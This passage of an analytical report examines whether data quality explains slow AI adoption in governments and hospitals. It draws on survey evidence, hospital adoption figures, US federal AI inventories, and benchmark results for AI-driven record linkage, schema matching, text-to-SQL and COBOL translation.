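The 62 percent figure also does not show whether bodies with data problems adopted AI less often. Of the 87 bodies, 32 had deployed AI and 55 had not, and about 54 named data as a barrier. Those 54 could include 20 that had deployed AI and 34 that had not, in which case the share naming data would be 62 percent in both groups and would not help predict whether a body used AI. They could also include 10 that had deployed AI and 44 that had not, in which case the shares would be 31 and 80 percent, a strong association.

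The NAO published the barriers only for all 87 bodies combined. In August 2024 it refused a freedom of information request for the survey, saying the bodies had answered in confidence. Confidentiality probably made their answers franker, but it prevents outsiders from checking which split is more accurate.

Even a strong association between data sharing and AI adoption could come from a shared cause. In Capgemini's survey, 76 percent of national agencies were exploring or using generative AI, compared with 59 percent of regional and 52 percent of local ones. The shares that had begun rolling out data sharing were 54, 28 and 20 percent, respectively. Capgemini attributes the gap in AI to budgets, which could also explain the gap in data sharing.

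Using AI might also lead public bodies to complain more about their data, because a body that has never tried to build a model may not know how bad its records are.

Some respondents may blame poor data for decisions they made for other reasons. A manager who doubts that AI is worthwhile, or fears a scandal, can cite poor data without criticising anyone senior. Surveys cannot easily detect this, but there is some reason to suspect it, because the British review lists fear of reputational damage among the reasons organisations do not share data.

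SAS's *Global study finds many government organizations overrelying on unproven AI*, based on research with the analyst firm IDC, warns that agencies may be deploying advanced AI on a "shaky data foundation". If so, poor data is worsening the results of AI more than it is delaying adoption.

### Complaints that data cannot explain

Public workers in the newest surveys report obstacles even to using general assistants, which need no institutional data. InnovateUS, which trains public servants, collected more than 106,000 responses from American public workers before they took its courses. Blake (2026), in *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports*, writes that 51 percent had never used generative AI. The main reasons were gaps in awareness, skill and governance, which joining up their agencies' records would not have fixed. Among the non-users, 19 percent were unsure whether they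 were allowed to use it at work.

Workers who sign up for a course are probably less experienced than their colleagues. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) reports much higher use, based on a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. But only 18 percent of them thought their governments used AI effectively.

### Who pays for the surveys

Many of the organisations that publish these findings sell a solution to the problem. Capgemini advises governments on data systems, and its report recommends investing in cloud-based data infrastructure. *UK public sector cautious on AI productivity gains despite investment, research finds* (Horton, 2026) describes a YouGov survey for Snowflake, a data platform company, in which 500 British decision-makers named skills, data and governance as barriers. *AI ambitions collide with government's data reality*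 (Horton, 2026) covers a paper by a pre-sales employee of Aker Systems, which argues that governments must modernise their data infrastructure first.

A poll with a different kind of sponsor was more optimistic. Market Connections' *State & Local Government Agentic AI Readiness Report* found that 70 percent of American state and local leaders considered their agencies at least somewhat prepared for AI agents. The sponsor, OutSystems, sells software for building applications and agents, so it benefits if agencies feel ready to buy.

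The NAO, which has nothing to sell, also found concern about data in 62 percent of government bodies, so the sponsors did not invent it. But sponsors can influence the questions, the answer options and which result becomes the headline.

### No common scale for "ready"

Capgemini's and OutSystems' results also differ because "ready" meant different things. Capgemini asked about data for training models, while Market Connections asked about preparedness in general and counted answers of "somewhat" as prepared.

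Even within one survey, the share of organisations that count as mature depends on the cut-off. Capgemini reports that fewer than a quarter are highly mature in any aspect of data readiness. For identifying and collecting data, the area closest to having usable data, 23 percent rated themselves "very mature" and another 43 percent "moderately mature", about two thirds in total. For data and AI skills, only 23 percent chose either rating.

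Capgemini also classed a third of the organisations as "frontrunners" because they scored above the sample average on both data tools and data habits. The share of frontrunners would therefore stay the same if every organisation improved by the same amount. Keeping more data in the cloud raises an organisation's score, although records on its own servers can also be complete, well matched and lawful to use.

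Other measures leave out data, cover more than data, or count AI use itself. The Center for Data Innovation's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* scores governments on enthusiasm, empowerment, enablement, embedding and education, none of which measures the state of their records. *From Knowledge to Legitimacy* (Mitra, Sumona and colleagues, 2026) defines readiness for AI in disease surveillance partly by justice and public trust. The OECD's AI maturity score measures how far governments already use AI, so using it to predict adoption would be circular.

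### Following the same bodies over time

None of these surveys followed the same organisations over time to see whether those with poor data adopted AI more slowly. Capgemini compares its results with a 2020 survey, but the earlier survey covered a different sample of 100 public organisations. The OECD tried to track individual AI projects from its earlier reports and found few updates on what had become of them.

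The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports on a survey of national governments in which 33 member countries took part in 2023 and 36 in 2025, without the United States or Germany. The OECD concludes that AI use expands fastest where foundations are strong, but its evidence mainly compares government activities, such as internal administration and policymaking. The OECD does not test whether countries with better data in 2023 adopted AI faster afterwards.

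Such a test would have few cases. In 2023, 23 of the 33 countries already used AI for internal processes, which leaves ten that could have started by 2025. A country counts as a user even if only one agency has one application.

The NAO could learn more by surveying the same 87 bodies again, but they are probably too few to show whether data problems slow AI adoption. If the 55 that had not deployed AI in 2023 named data as often as the rest, 34 would have called it a barrier and 21 would not. Suppose that 40 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second had since adopted AI. That 20-point gap would be only about 1.5 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. Detecting an effect of that size would take several hundred organisations, and researchers would need to record their budgets and the kinds of AI they wanted as well as the state of their data.

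## Where AI has been adopted since 2023

Researchers can test whether poor data slows adoption by comparing American hospitals' use of AI that needs well-ordered records with their use of AI that does not. This is a better test than looking at stated barriers. More than 2,000 general hospitals answer the American Hospital Association's yearly information technology survey.

### Predictive AI in hospitals

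Predictive AI, which needs structured records, was built into the EHR at 71 percent of hospitals in 2024, up from 66 percent in 2023 (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). Adoption varied greatly among hospitals.

| Hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 71% |
| In a multi-hospital system | 81% | 86% |
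| Independent | 31% | 37% |
| With the leading EHR vendor | 87% | 90% |
| With any other vendor | 48% | 50% |
| Non-profit | 75% | 80% |
| For-profit | 60% | 69% |
| Government-owned | 39% | 44% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 53% | 59% |
| 400 beds or more | 90% | 96% |

Adoption of predictive AI grew in every group of hospitals, but the gaps between groups barely closed. Hospitals in a system led independent hospitals by 50 percentage points in 2023 and 49 in 2024. Nearly all hospitals had a certified EHR by then, so most of those without predictive AI had digital records. Those records may have been in worse condition, but Chang and colleagues did not compare adoption with the state of each hospital's data.

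The fastest-growing uses were administrative. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36 to 61 percent in a year, and the share using it for scheduling rose from 51 to 67 percent. The share using it to predict inpatient risks, already 92 percent, did not change significantly. Hospitals had long kept billing and appointment data in software, and those data cannot have improved enough in twelve months to explain the 25-point rise in billing use. Better products or pressure on costs are more likely reasons.

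### Generative AI overtakes it

Adoption of generative AI started later. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 31.5 percent of hospitals had it in their electronic health records in 2024 and 24.7 percent planned to add it within a year. The other 43.7 percent had more distant plans, had no plans, or did not know.

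Hospitals that already used predictive AI were much more likely to use generative AI. Of those with machine-learning models in their EHR, 53 percent also used generative AI, compared with 4.5 percent of hospitals that used no predictive models. After adjusting for size, ownership, finances and vendor, Everson and colleagues estimated that the first group was still 26 percentage points more likely to be using generative AI or planning to use it within a year. This may be because both kinds of AI benefit from good data, or because both need money, technical staff and a willing software supplier.

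Caution also played a part in how soon hospitals adopted generative AI. Hospitals that checked most or all of their predictive models for accuracy and bias, and monitored them after launch, were 12 percentage points less likely than hospitals that did only one of these to have already started using generative AI, rather than still be planning to.

Based on these plans, Everson and colleagues expected about half of hospitals to be using generative AI by the end of 2025. The share was already higher in the next survey, which ran from April to October 2025. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77 percent of the hospitals analyzed used generative AI, 69 percent used predictive AI and 81 percent used at least one. The survey covered general hospitals and 55 percent replied. The analysis includes the 2,203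 that answered the AI questions and had complete data.

The new totals include tools that run outside the EHR, which the 2024 figures left out. Use of generative AI inside the EHR rose from 31.5 to 61 percent, more than the 56 percent who were using it or planning to the year before.

The apparent fall in predictive AI by the same count, from 71 to 57 percent, is probably due to changes in measurement. The 2025 questionnaire asked about tools inside and outside the EHR in separate questions, and the earlier figure leaves out hospitals that answered "don't know". Such changes also make the growth of generative AI less certain, though they are unlikely to explain most of its 30-point rise.

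The logistic formula, with a ceiling of 100 percent, gives rough estimates of how long each type of AI would take to go from 10 to 90 percent of hospitals. Predictive AI, which grew from 66 to 71 percent in a year, would take about 19 years. Generative AI, which grew from 31.5 to 61 percent, would take less than four. Each estimate rests on two points, and the first would be much shorter if predictive AI had a ceiling of, say, 80 percent. Even so, Richwine and colleagues note that generative AI has spread faster than EHRs did under the federal subsidies.

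### Sixteen uses and the data they need

The 2025 survey also covered 16 specific uses. The most common was ambient documentation, in which software records a conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the clinical note. The table groups the main uses by the data they draw on.

| Use of AI in 2025 | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| **Speech, or text from outside the record** | |
| Drafting notes from conversations | 73% |
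| Chatbot for patients | 32% |
| **The hospital's own structured records and images** | |
| Predicting risks for inpatients | 70% |
| Identifying high-risk outpatients | 59% |
| Interpreting medical images | 55% |
| Scheduling | 53% |
| Billing | 53% |
| **The hospital's own chart, read as text** | |
| Suggesting billing codes | 45% |
| Writing discharge summaries | 34% |
| Summarising the chart for the next nursing shift | 33% |
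| **Records from elsewhere** | |
| Summarising the chart of a patient arriving from another setting | 26% |

Much of generative AI's lead over predictive AI comes from drafting notes, a document task that doesn't need linked records. Every other generative use is less common than predicting risks for inpatients, which depends on well-structured data. Forecasters who look only at the totals could therefore wrongly conclude that generative AI in general has overtaken predictive AI.

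The least common of the 16 uses, summarising the chart of a patient who arrives from elsewhere, is also the one most likely to need another institution's records. It is technically close to summarising a chart for the next nursing shift, but only 26 percent of hospitals do it, compared with 33 percent for the nursing summary. The seven-point gap is consistent with outside records being a modest obstacle. It could also reflect lower demand, since nurses change shift several times a day and transfers are rarer.

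Identifying high-risk outpatients in principle requires linked records, but more than half of hospitals do it. Many presumably make rougher predictions from the records they have.

### Data, money or the vendor

If poor data kept some hospitals from predictive AI, those hospitals should still have been able to adopt generative AI, since its most popular use needs so little data. Richwine and colleagues published the overlap. In 2025, 66 percent of hospitals used both kinds, 12 percent used only generative AI, 3 percent used only predictive AI and 20 percent used neither. (Rounding takes the total to 101.)

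Only the 12 percent fit the pattern of a hospital held back by its data alone. The 20 percent that used neither had some problem that also kept them from using a tool for writing notes, though their data may have been poor as well. Data problems could also reduce how many predictive models the other hospitals run or how well the models work, but these totals don't measure either effect.

Richwine and colleagues also estimated how much each characteristic changed the likelihood of adoption when the others stayed the same.

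| Difference in adoption, in percentage points | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a multi-hospital system, against independent | +24 | +16 |
| Epic, against any other EHR vendor | +21 | +20 |
| 400 beds or more, against fewer than 100 | +14 | +9 |
| Operating margin in the top fifth | +13 | +11 |
| Critical access hospital (very small and remote) | −8 | −3 (not significant) |

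Every gap is larger for predictive AI than for generative AI, as expected if data explained the gaps, but the differences are mostly small and generally not statistically significant. Belonging to a system raises predictive adoption by 24 percentage points and generative adoption by 16, so at face value about two thirds of the advantage has nothing to do with structured records. The remaining third may come from data or from other things that predictive models need, such as statisticians, since systems are much more likely to build their own predictive models.

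Hospitals with the highest operating margins were 11 to 13 points ahead in adopting both kinds of AI, even after adjusting for size and system membership. The survey doesn't show whether they spent the extra money on software, staff or better records.

Hospitals that use Epic, the leading EHR vendor, are about 20 percentage points ahead of other hospitals in adopting both predictive models and software that listens to conversations. Better-structured data might explain the lead in predictive models, but it should help much less with the listening software. A simpler explanation is that hospitals get AI through software their staff already use. Among hospitals with predictive models in 2024, 48 percent of those that got such models from their EHR vendor also used generative AI, compared with 12 percent of the rest.

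In 2025, 85 percent of hospitals with generative AI used a third-party tool, and 61 percent used one from their EHR vendor. The source depended on the task. Among hospitals that generated patient portal messages, 77 percent relied only on their EHR vendor, whereas 83 percent of those with patient chatbots relied only on other sources. EHR vendors have an advantage in messaging because a message has to draw on the patient's record and be saved to it, while a chatbot can run separately. Access to the EHR through standard interfaces is itself a form of data readiness, and poor access may explain part of the apparent influence of vendors. Hospitals also choose their vendors, and those that chose Epic may differ in ways the survey does not capture.

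A small number of decisions may also account for much of the growth. In 2024, 6.5 percent of for-profit hospitals used generative AI in their electronic health records, but 51 percent planned to within a year, compared with 21 percent of non-profits. A few head offices seem to be deciding for many hospitals, and adoption can jump when one large system signs a contract. About 70 percent of American hospitals belong to systems, so a survey of 2,203 hospitals covers far fewer than 2,203 independent decisions.

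### A model that travelled badly

Adoption is weak evidence that a tool works. Epic's first sepsis model, which missed two thirds of cases, came out in 2018 and reached hundreds of hospitals. Later studies show that its accuracy varied considerably between hospitals.

The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who does not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three outside studies covering more than 900,000 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65. In one group of nine hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.54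 to 0.72.

The drop in performance varied across other Epic models. A model for end-of-life care fell from 0.89 in Epic's own tests to 0.76 elsewhere, and one for missed appointments fell from 0.77 to 0.62. A score for predicting patient deterioration hardly changed, from 0.80 to 0.79. Forecasters therefore cannot lower every vendor's figures by the same amount.

In 2022, Epic released a second sepsis model that removed the faults critics had identified in the first and that each hospital could tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, while the old model, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. All four systems had tuned the new model, so the study does not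 show how it would perform without tuning.

Even after tuning, the score threshold needed to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold without checking could miss many patients. The model did worst at the two sites that treat the most complex cases, where sepsis more often begins during the stay. At Michigan, 30 percent of sepsis cases met the criteria within an hour of evaluation and before the hospital had a blood count. Epic advises against relying on the score without one. The count was missing because nobody had yet taken or processed the blood sample, not because another institution held the data.

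These hospitals used the same vendor's software and had the right to run a model on their own records. Their data were ready by the usual definition, but the first model still did not transfer well because patients and working routines differed. Local tuning helps but requires several years of usable records, so data readiness may affect how well a predictive model works more than whether a hospital adopts it.

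The second model's benefit to patients is unknown. Wong and colleagues did not measure deaths. They found that staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. By August 2025 the second model was running in 731 hospitals, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### What federal agencies report

Government adoption is harder to measure. US federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, and the 2025 edition lists 3,611. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase since 2024 at 105 percent, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69 percent. The 105 percent figure is based on a 2024 total of 1,757, while the 69 percent figure is consistent with the total of 2,133 reported in PYMNTS's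 *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*.

Part of either increase comes from changes in reporting. NASA's disclosed uses rose from 18 to 425. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that, according to a NASA spokeswoman, the agency had begun to include research projects and had not greatly changed its use of AI. Excluding NASA from both years lowers the 69 percent increase to about 51 percent.

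Most of the 3,611 entries in the federal government's AI inventory are not in routine use. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a count rebuilt from the government's own file, lists 1,040 as deployed, 440 as pilots, 1,479 as in earlier stages and 314 as retired. The rest have no stage listed.

The inventory also doesn't show how widely general assistants have spread. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies may report 20 common uses collectively, including drafting documents, summarising reports, transcribing meetings and generating code. A chatbot that tens of thousands of people use can therefore appear as a single line, just like a pilot in one office. According to FedScoop, an OMB official told a conference that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025.

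GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that generative AI uses at 11 US agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Other AI uses at those agencies grew more slowly, by about half, from 539 to 828. Of the generative uses, 61 percent supported internal work such as writing and finding information, and 15 percent supported services to the public. More than half of the generative uses were still being considered, bought or developed.

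Uses that might join people's records to improve a service are a small part of the inventory. AI Analytics counts 56 in benefits processing and 150 in service delivery, about 6 percent of the total, though agencies left the topic blank for many entries. Some of these 206 are call-centre tools or document readers, while some law enforcement entries may well link records. OMB's form has fields for whether a use involves personal information and what data trained the model, but none for whether records came from another agency, so nobody can count linked-record uses from its standard answers.

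The inventory may also omit the uses most relevant to data sharing. It doesn't cover the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. According to Brookings, it leaves out any AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, whose staff sought access to records across the government in 2025.

As with hospitals, larger agencies have adopted more AI. Agencies with more than 15,000 employees reported an average of 211 uses in 2025, up from 114 the year before, while those with fewer than 1,000 averaged five, up from four. This is partly because a department with many offices has more places to use AI. But agencies that hold a lot of data do not always report many uses. The Social Security Administration, which has records on nearly every American, reported 33, although 17 of them concerned services or benefits.

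Government agencies also seem to need outside suppliers to put AI systems into service, though they can build prototypes themselves. Where agencies reported how they had developed a system, contractors had a part in 72 percent of deployed uses but only about half of those not yet deployed. Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into widely used office software, appeared in 102 uses, and Anthropic's Claude in 25. The administration later ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute with the Pentagon, so adoption can also fall for reasons unrelated to data.

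OMB asks agencies to list the "expected benefits" of each AI use in their inventories, but its form has no field for measured benefits. Agencies must report extra safeguards, such as testing before launch, for deployed uses that are the main basis for important decisions. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of these entries lacked some of the required information.

### Countries with national registers

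Denmark has given residents a personal identification number since 1968, and Estonian agencies have exchanged records through a common system, X-Road, since 2001. If fragmented data were the main obstacle to uses of AI that depend on linked records, both countries should have adopted them well before the United States.

Estonia joined up some services early. Since 2019 it has offered parents family benefits after a birth without waiting for an application, much as the Dutch reform is meant to do for pensioners. The service doesn't need AI, because ordinary software can work out who is entitled to what once the birth, the parents and the rules are all on record. Good registers may therefore reduce the need for AI in some of the tasks where data-poor countries hope to use it, and counting AI uses would not capture that benefit.

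It is unsettled whether registers also led countries to adopt linked-record AI sooner. A fair comparison would count the same kinds of use from the same starting date in several countries with registers and several without, and note which uses had gone beyond a pilot. It would also have to separate the effect of registers from that of other advantages. Denmark and Estonia are small and have invested in digital government for decades, so they might have adopted AI early even with worse records. Privacy law and public opinion could also slow adoption in countries with registers, since a country where agencies can easily combine personal files has more reason to limit how those files are used.

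## Can AI prepare the data itself?

Denmark and Estonia spent decades building registers that agencies can easily link. Countries without such registers may not have to repeat all that work if AI can sort out the records they already have. Forecasts based on how long it took people to match records by hand would then be too slow. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested AI on most of the steps involved, and it did much better on some than on others.

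### Matching the columns of two databases

To combine two databases, someone has to work out which column in one corresponds to which column in the other. *LLMATCH* (2025) estimates that matching a single pair of complex databases by hand can take two experts up to 500 hours.

Steiner and Bizer (2026), in *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models*, used GPT-5.2 to match columns across datasets and carry out the later steps of combining them. The model had to merge three datasets into one in each of three cases: video games, companies and music releases. Graduate students had done the same work by hand. The students and the model both found all 67 correct pairs of columns. Two of the datasets had headings such as "Attribute_1", so the model had to infer what those columns meant from their values. It distinguished companies' assets from their revenue by the size of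 the numbers. Matching the columns with the model cost six cents in total for the three cases.

The usual score for matching is F1, which combines precision (the share of reported matches that are right) with recall (the share of true matches found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model and the students scored a perfect 1, while older software that compares column names averaged 0.32. But each dataset was a single table with at most ten columns, and all the data were public, so the model may have been trained on them. A benefits system may store one household's records across dozens of tables that no outsider has seen.

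Poor documentation also makes AI less useful. *Towards Scalable Schema Mapping using Large Language Models* (2025) tested column matching on health data and found that written descriptions of the columns helped the model most. Many columns had no description, and privacy rules limited the sample values the model could see instead.

### Deciding whether two records belong to one person

Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, used software to look for 2,000 North Carolina voters who had moved house among a million voter records from two years later. The software could use only names and birth years, and Dasanaike checked its matches against voter numbers hidden from it. In a second version, Dasanaike removed the true records of 400 of the voters to see how often the software would link them to someone else.

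| Method | F1 when everyone has a match | People without a match whom it linked anyway |
|---|---|---|
| fuzzylink (GPT-5.2 judges sample pairs) | 0.971 | 1.0% |
| fastLink (statistical, no language model) | 0.967 | 1.8% |
| EnsembleLink (freely available AI models) | 0.975 | 6.5% |
| Splink (statistical, no language model) | 0.974 | 8.8% |

Software without language models had already largely solved this test. The four methods have nearly the same F1 scores, but their numbers of wrong links differ by up to a factor of nine, and wrong links matter more to an agency than F1. The GPT-5.2 method cost about $2 to run on the voter records.

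Language models help much more when the same name is written differently in each file. Dasanaike also matched names of people, places and organisations in six languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian, to their English forms. EnsembleLink scored 0.76 and the two statistical methods scored below 0.06. An agency whose clients' names have been transliterated in several ways would gain a lot, but it would have to watch for errors, because EnsembleLink wrongly linked a third of the names that had no counterpart.

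Language models can also label the data used to train cheaper matching software. Steiner and Bizer had GPT-5.2 label example pairs of records, then trained ordinary classifiers on them. The classifiers averaged 0.937, compared with 0.916 when trained on the students' labels. The AI labels cost about $5 for all three cases.

The model did worse at choosing between conflicting values once records had been joined. Averaged over the three cases, settings that relied on the model's own checks picked the right value 76 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for settings where people did the checks. The gap was widest for companies, where the model compared old revenue figures with current ones. Each case had only 15 to 23 test items. Still, an agency could easily run into the same problem with figures from different periods, because benefits depend on a person's income in a particular month.

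### Ten thousand wrong joins

Suppose an agency uses software to match a million benefit recipients to records held by another body. If the software attaches the wrong person's record to 1 percent of them, it is 99 percent accurate by this measure but still makes 10,000 wrong matches.

The share of matches that are wrong can be much higher than 1 percent, because it depends on how many people really are in the other file. Say the agency is looking for undeclared income, and 20,000 of the million people have some. If the software finds 94 percent of them, as the GPT-5.2 method did with the voters, it makes 18,800 correct matches. Among the other 980,000 people, a 1 percent error rate adds 9,800 wrong matches. About a third of the 28,600 people on the agency's list would be there by mistake. With Splink's rates from the same test, more than four in five would be.

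The 1 percent rate comes from four wrong links among 400 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.5 percent. Dasanaike also set most methods' cut-offs to give the best F1, which treats missed and wrong matches as similar mistakes. An agency could require stronger evidence before accepting a match, but it would then miss more true ones. It could also use more fields, such as an address or a national number, though American hospitals have no national number for their patients.

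The accuracy an agency needs depends on how it will use the joined records. A wrong join wastes a letter if the agency is writing to people about unclaimed pensions, but it can leave someone without rent money if the agency is stopping payments. Staff therefore have to check each case before payments stop, as American law already requires for many matching programmes. At 15 minutes each, 28,600 checks take 7,150 hours, or more than four people's work for a year, while the software might finish the matching in a few days.

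Wrong joins can also lead to more wrong joins. *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (2026) describes this in systems that use a language model to add records to a person's profile one at a time: the larger the profile, the more readily the system adds another record to it.

### Turning notes into coded fields

Hospitals record much of their patient information as free text. Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR) is a widely used standard for storing each part of a record, such as a prescription or test result, as a small document with fixed fields. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Standardizing Clinical Data* (Riquelme-Tornel, Costa del Amo and Martínez-Costa, 2026) reports that the time and specialist staff needed to convert old systems are a barrier to wider use of such standards.

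In *Using a Diverse Test Suite to Assess Large Language Models* (August 2025), models answered questions about the FHIR standard well but did much worse at converting clinical notes into FHIR format. *Infherno* (2025) addressed formatting errors by running every output through a checker and sending it back to the model until it fitted the format. But a record can fit the format and still be wrong. If a doctor writes "? diabetes" to note a suspicion, the software can produce a correctly formatted entry for a diagnosis that nobody has made.

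Even converted data can be hard to use. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 2,931 clinical questions about records already in FHIR, and the agents struggled both to retrieve the right entries and to reason about them.

A hospital can also leave its notes as they are and have a model read them when a question comes up. *LLM-in-the-Loop execution of clinical quality language* (Eapen, Adaramewa and Li, 2026) connected a language model to software that runs standard queries on patient records. When a query reached free text, the model read the text and answered yes or no. Two models running on local computers were right 72 and 93 percent of the time. That may be enough to draw up a list of patients for a nurse to review, but probably not to decide treatment. If this approach becomes reliable, hospitals will no longer need to do some of the conversion work they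 have put off for years.

### Questions over large databases

Analysts usually query databases in a language called SQL. AI systems have largely solved the older tests of turning English questions into SQL. On Spider, which covers 200 fairly tidy databases, the best systems score 91 percent, and *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) reports performance equal to people's.

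The Spider 2.0 benchmark uses company databases, which often have more than a thousand columns, according to the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026). On its 547-question Snowflake version, several earlier agents scored 23 to 31 percent. The agent in Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon's *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) scored 94 percent using Gemini 3 Pro, the third-highest score on the official leaderboard. Two of the three researchers work for the company that makes the agent.

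The system depends on a description of each database that people prepare beforehand. The description gives cryptic columns plain names, explains them, and records how the tables join. The agent asks for data in those terms, ordinary software translates the request into correct SQL, and the agent builds its final query from that SQL. Most of the remaining failures came from gaps in the descriptions or from differences between database systems, and the system scored only 56 percent on the 18 questions written for Snowflake itself. Kim and colleagues warn that descriptions can also gradually come to give away the answers to known questions. The test is therefore close to solved for well-documented databases, which agencies with poor data readiness often lack.

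Errors in the tests make scores harder to interpret. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found mistakes or ambiguities in 63 percent of the 121 Spider 2.0 Snowflake questions with public answers, and in 53 percent of a sample from BIRD, another popular test. After they corrected 100 BIRD questions, one agent's score rose from 62 to 81 percent and its rank from seventh to first. Spider's maintainers updated their answers after the audit and before Kim and colleagues published their score.

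The closest test to an agency's situation is the Data Agent Benchmark, from *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed six organisations that were building data agents, then damaged open datasets to reproduce the problems those organisations described. They split each dataset across two or more databases, gave the same item different identifiers in each, and buried facts in free text. In a dataset on US government spending, one contract's value might be written as "1.5M" and another's as "one million five hundred thousand dollars".

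The best of three agents, which ran on GPT-5.5, answered 57 percent of the 104 questions correctly on a single try and 70 percent in at least one of five tries. Each try cost about 93 cents. It got half of the government spending questions right. The agents usually found the right tables, and nearly 90 percent of wrong answers came from a faulty plan or faulty code. One agent searched medical text for "MALE" and counted the women too, because the word also appears inside "FEMALE". Developers have since released stronger models, so the 57 percent figure is probably out of date. But Ma and colleagues caution that even a good score would not show that an agent is ready for regulated fields.

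AI also performed poorly on messy data in other recent tests. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026) found low accuracy on questions about open government data. *DAComp* (Lei et al., 2026) found success rates under 20 percent when agents had to build whole data pipelines.

Running an agent several times and trusting the majority does not remove the risk, because every run can make the same mistake. The KDD Cup 2026, a contest for data agents, used the 410 tasks of *DataSpace* (2026), which mix tables, documents and video. *A Design Space for Data Agents* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined the ten best entries. The winner chose its tables by voting over several rounds. In five of 33 tasks it left out a table that the reference solution used, and in two of those the table got no votes in any of five rounds. An agency has no reference solution that would reveal such a mistake.

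### Old government code

Many agencies still run on programs in COBOL, a language from 1959. The code can be the only full account of what a field means or how the agency calculates a payment, so people may have to understand it before they can share the data. Replacing these programs is expensive. *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (2025) cites the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which spent five years and $749.9 million on its migration. The paper uses a group of AI agents to explain individual functions, files and whole programs. Such explanations could help an agency share its data without replacing the system.

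AI has become better at translating COBOL code but is not yet dependable. According to *COBOL-Coder* (2026), general models can often turn COBOL into reasonable Java, a modern language. However, the tests use single files, while real systems have many files that depend on each other. The paper favours tools that assist programmers over full automation. *SEDCoT* (2026) finds that translation from COBOL works less well than translation between mainstream languages. Its method generates test cases and repairs the errors they expose.

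The most dangerous errors are rare ones. A translated program can give the right result for most inputs but the wrong one for a few, such as pensioners with an unusual work history. *IRONPROOF* (2026) uses rule-based software to translate COBOL into Python. To catch rare errors, a mathematical solver then either proves that the two versions match or finds an input on which they differ, which a language model can use to repair the translation. An agency could trust code checked this way much more than a list of matched people, because no solver can prove that two records describe the same person.

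### Time saved at work

Steiner and Bizer estimate that the students needed at least 19 hours per case, while GPT-5.2 set up a comparable process in about two unattended hours for $9. There are fewer field results, and the clearest comes from Bosch, an engineering company rather than a public body.

In *Constraint-Guided Enterprise Data Mapping with Large Language Models*, Monka, Anantharam and colleagues (2026) matched vehicle records from different sources. One source might list a Panda with a 1,000 cc engine made between 1991 and 1996, and another a Fiat Panda with a 1.0-litre engine built in August 1993. A language model working alone tended to pick the entry with the most similar wording. The researchers added rules, which experts could write or correct, to remove impossible matches, such as those with a different engine size, before the model chose. In a test with many similar entries,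 this filter raised the F1 score from 0.08 to 0.66. A small model with the rules did as well as a leading model without them, at about a twenty-eighth of the cost.

In use at Bosch, the system cut experts' work to about a seventh of what it took with spreadsheets. This was not a controlled trial, and the average F1 of 0.70 left many errors for the experts to catch. If the British departments that spend 60 to 80 percent of their time cleaning and merging data could speed up that work as much, their projects would take between a third and half as long. Waiting for permission would then take up a larger share of the remaining time.

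Hospitals have mostly reported on early trials. *Extracting Medical Information From Unstructured Clinical Text Using Large Language Models* (Eryılmaz, Arzideh and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof of concept at University Hospital Essen in Germany. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a further step, in which a Brussels hospital put an assistant into its record system for a month. The assistant answered questions from patients' existing data and the hospital's documents. Of the 28 doctors in the pilot, 64 percent used it daily, mostly to summarise, find information and draft notes. These figures do not show how much time the doctors saved or how many answers were wrong.

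### Which obstacles AI can remove

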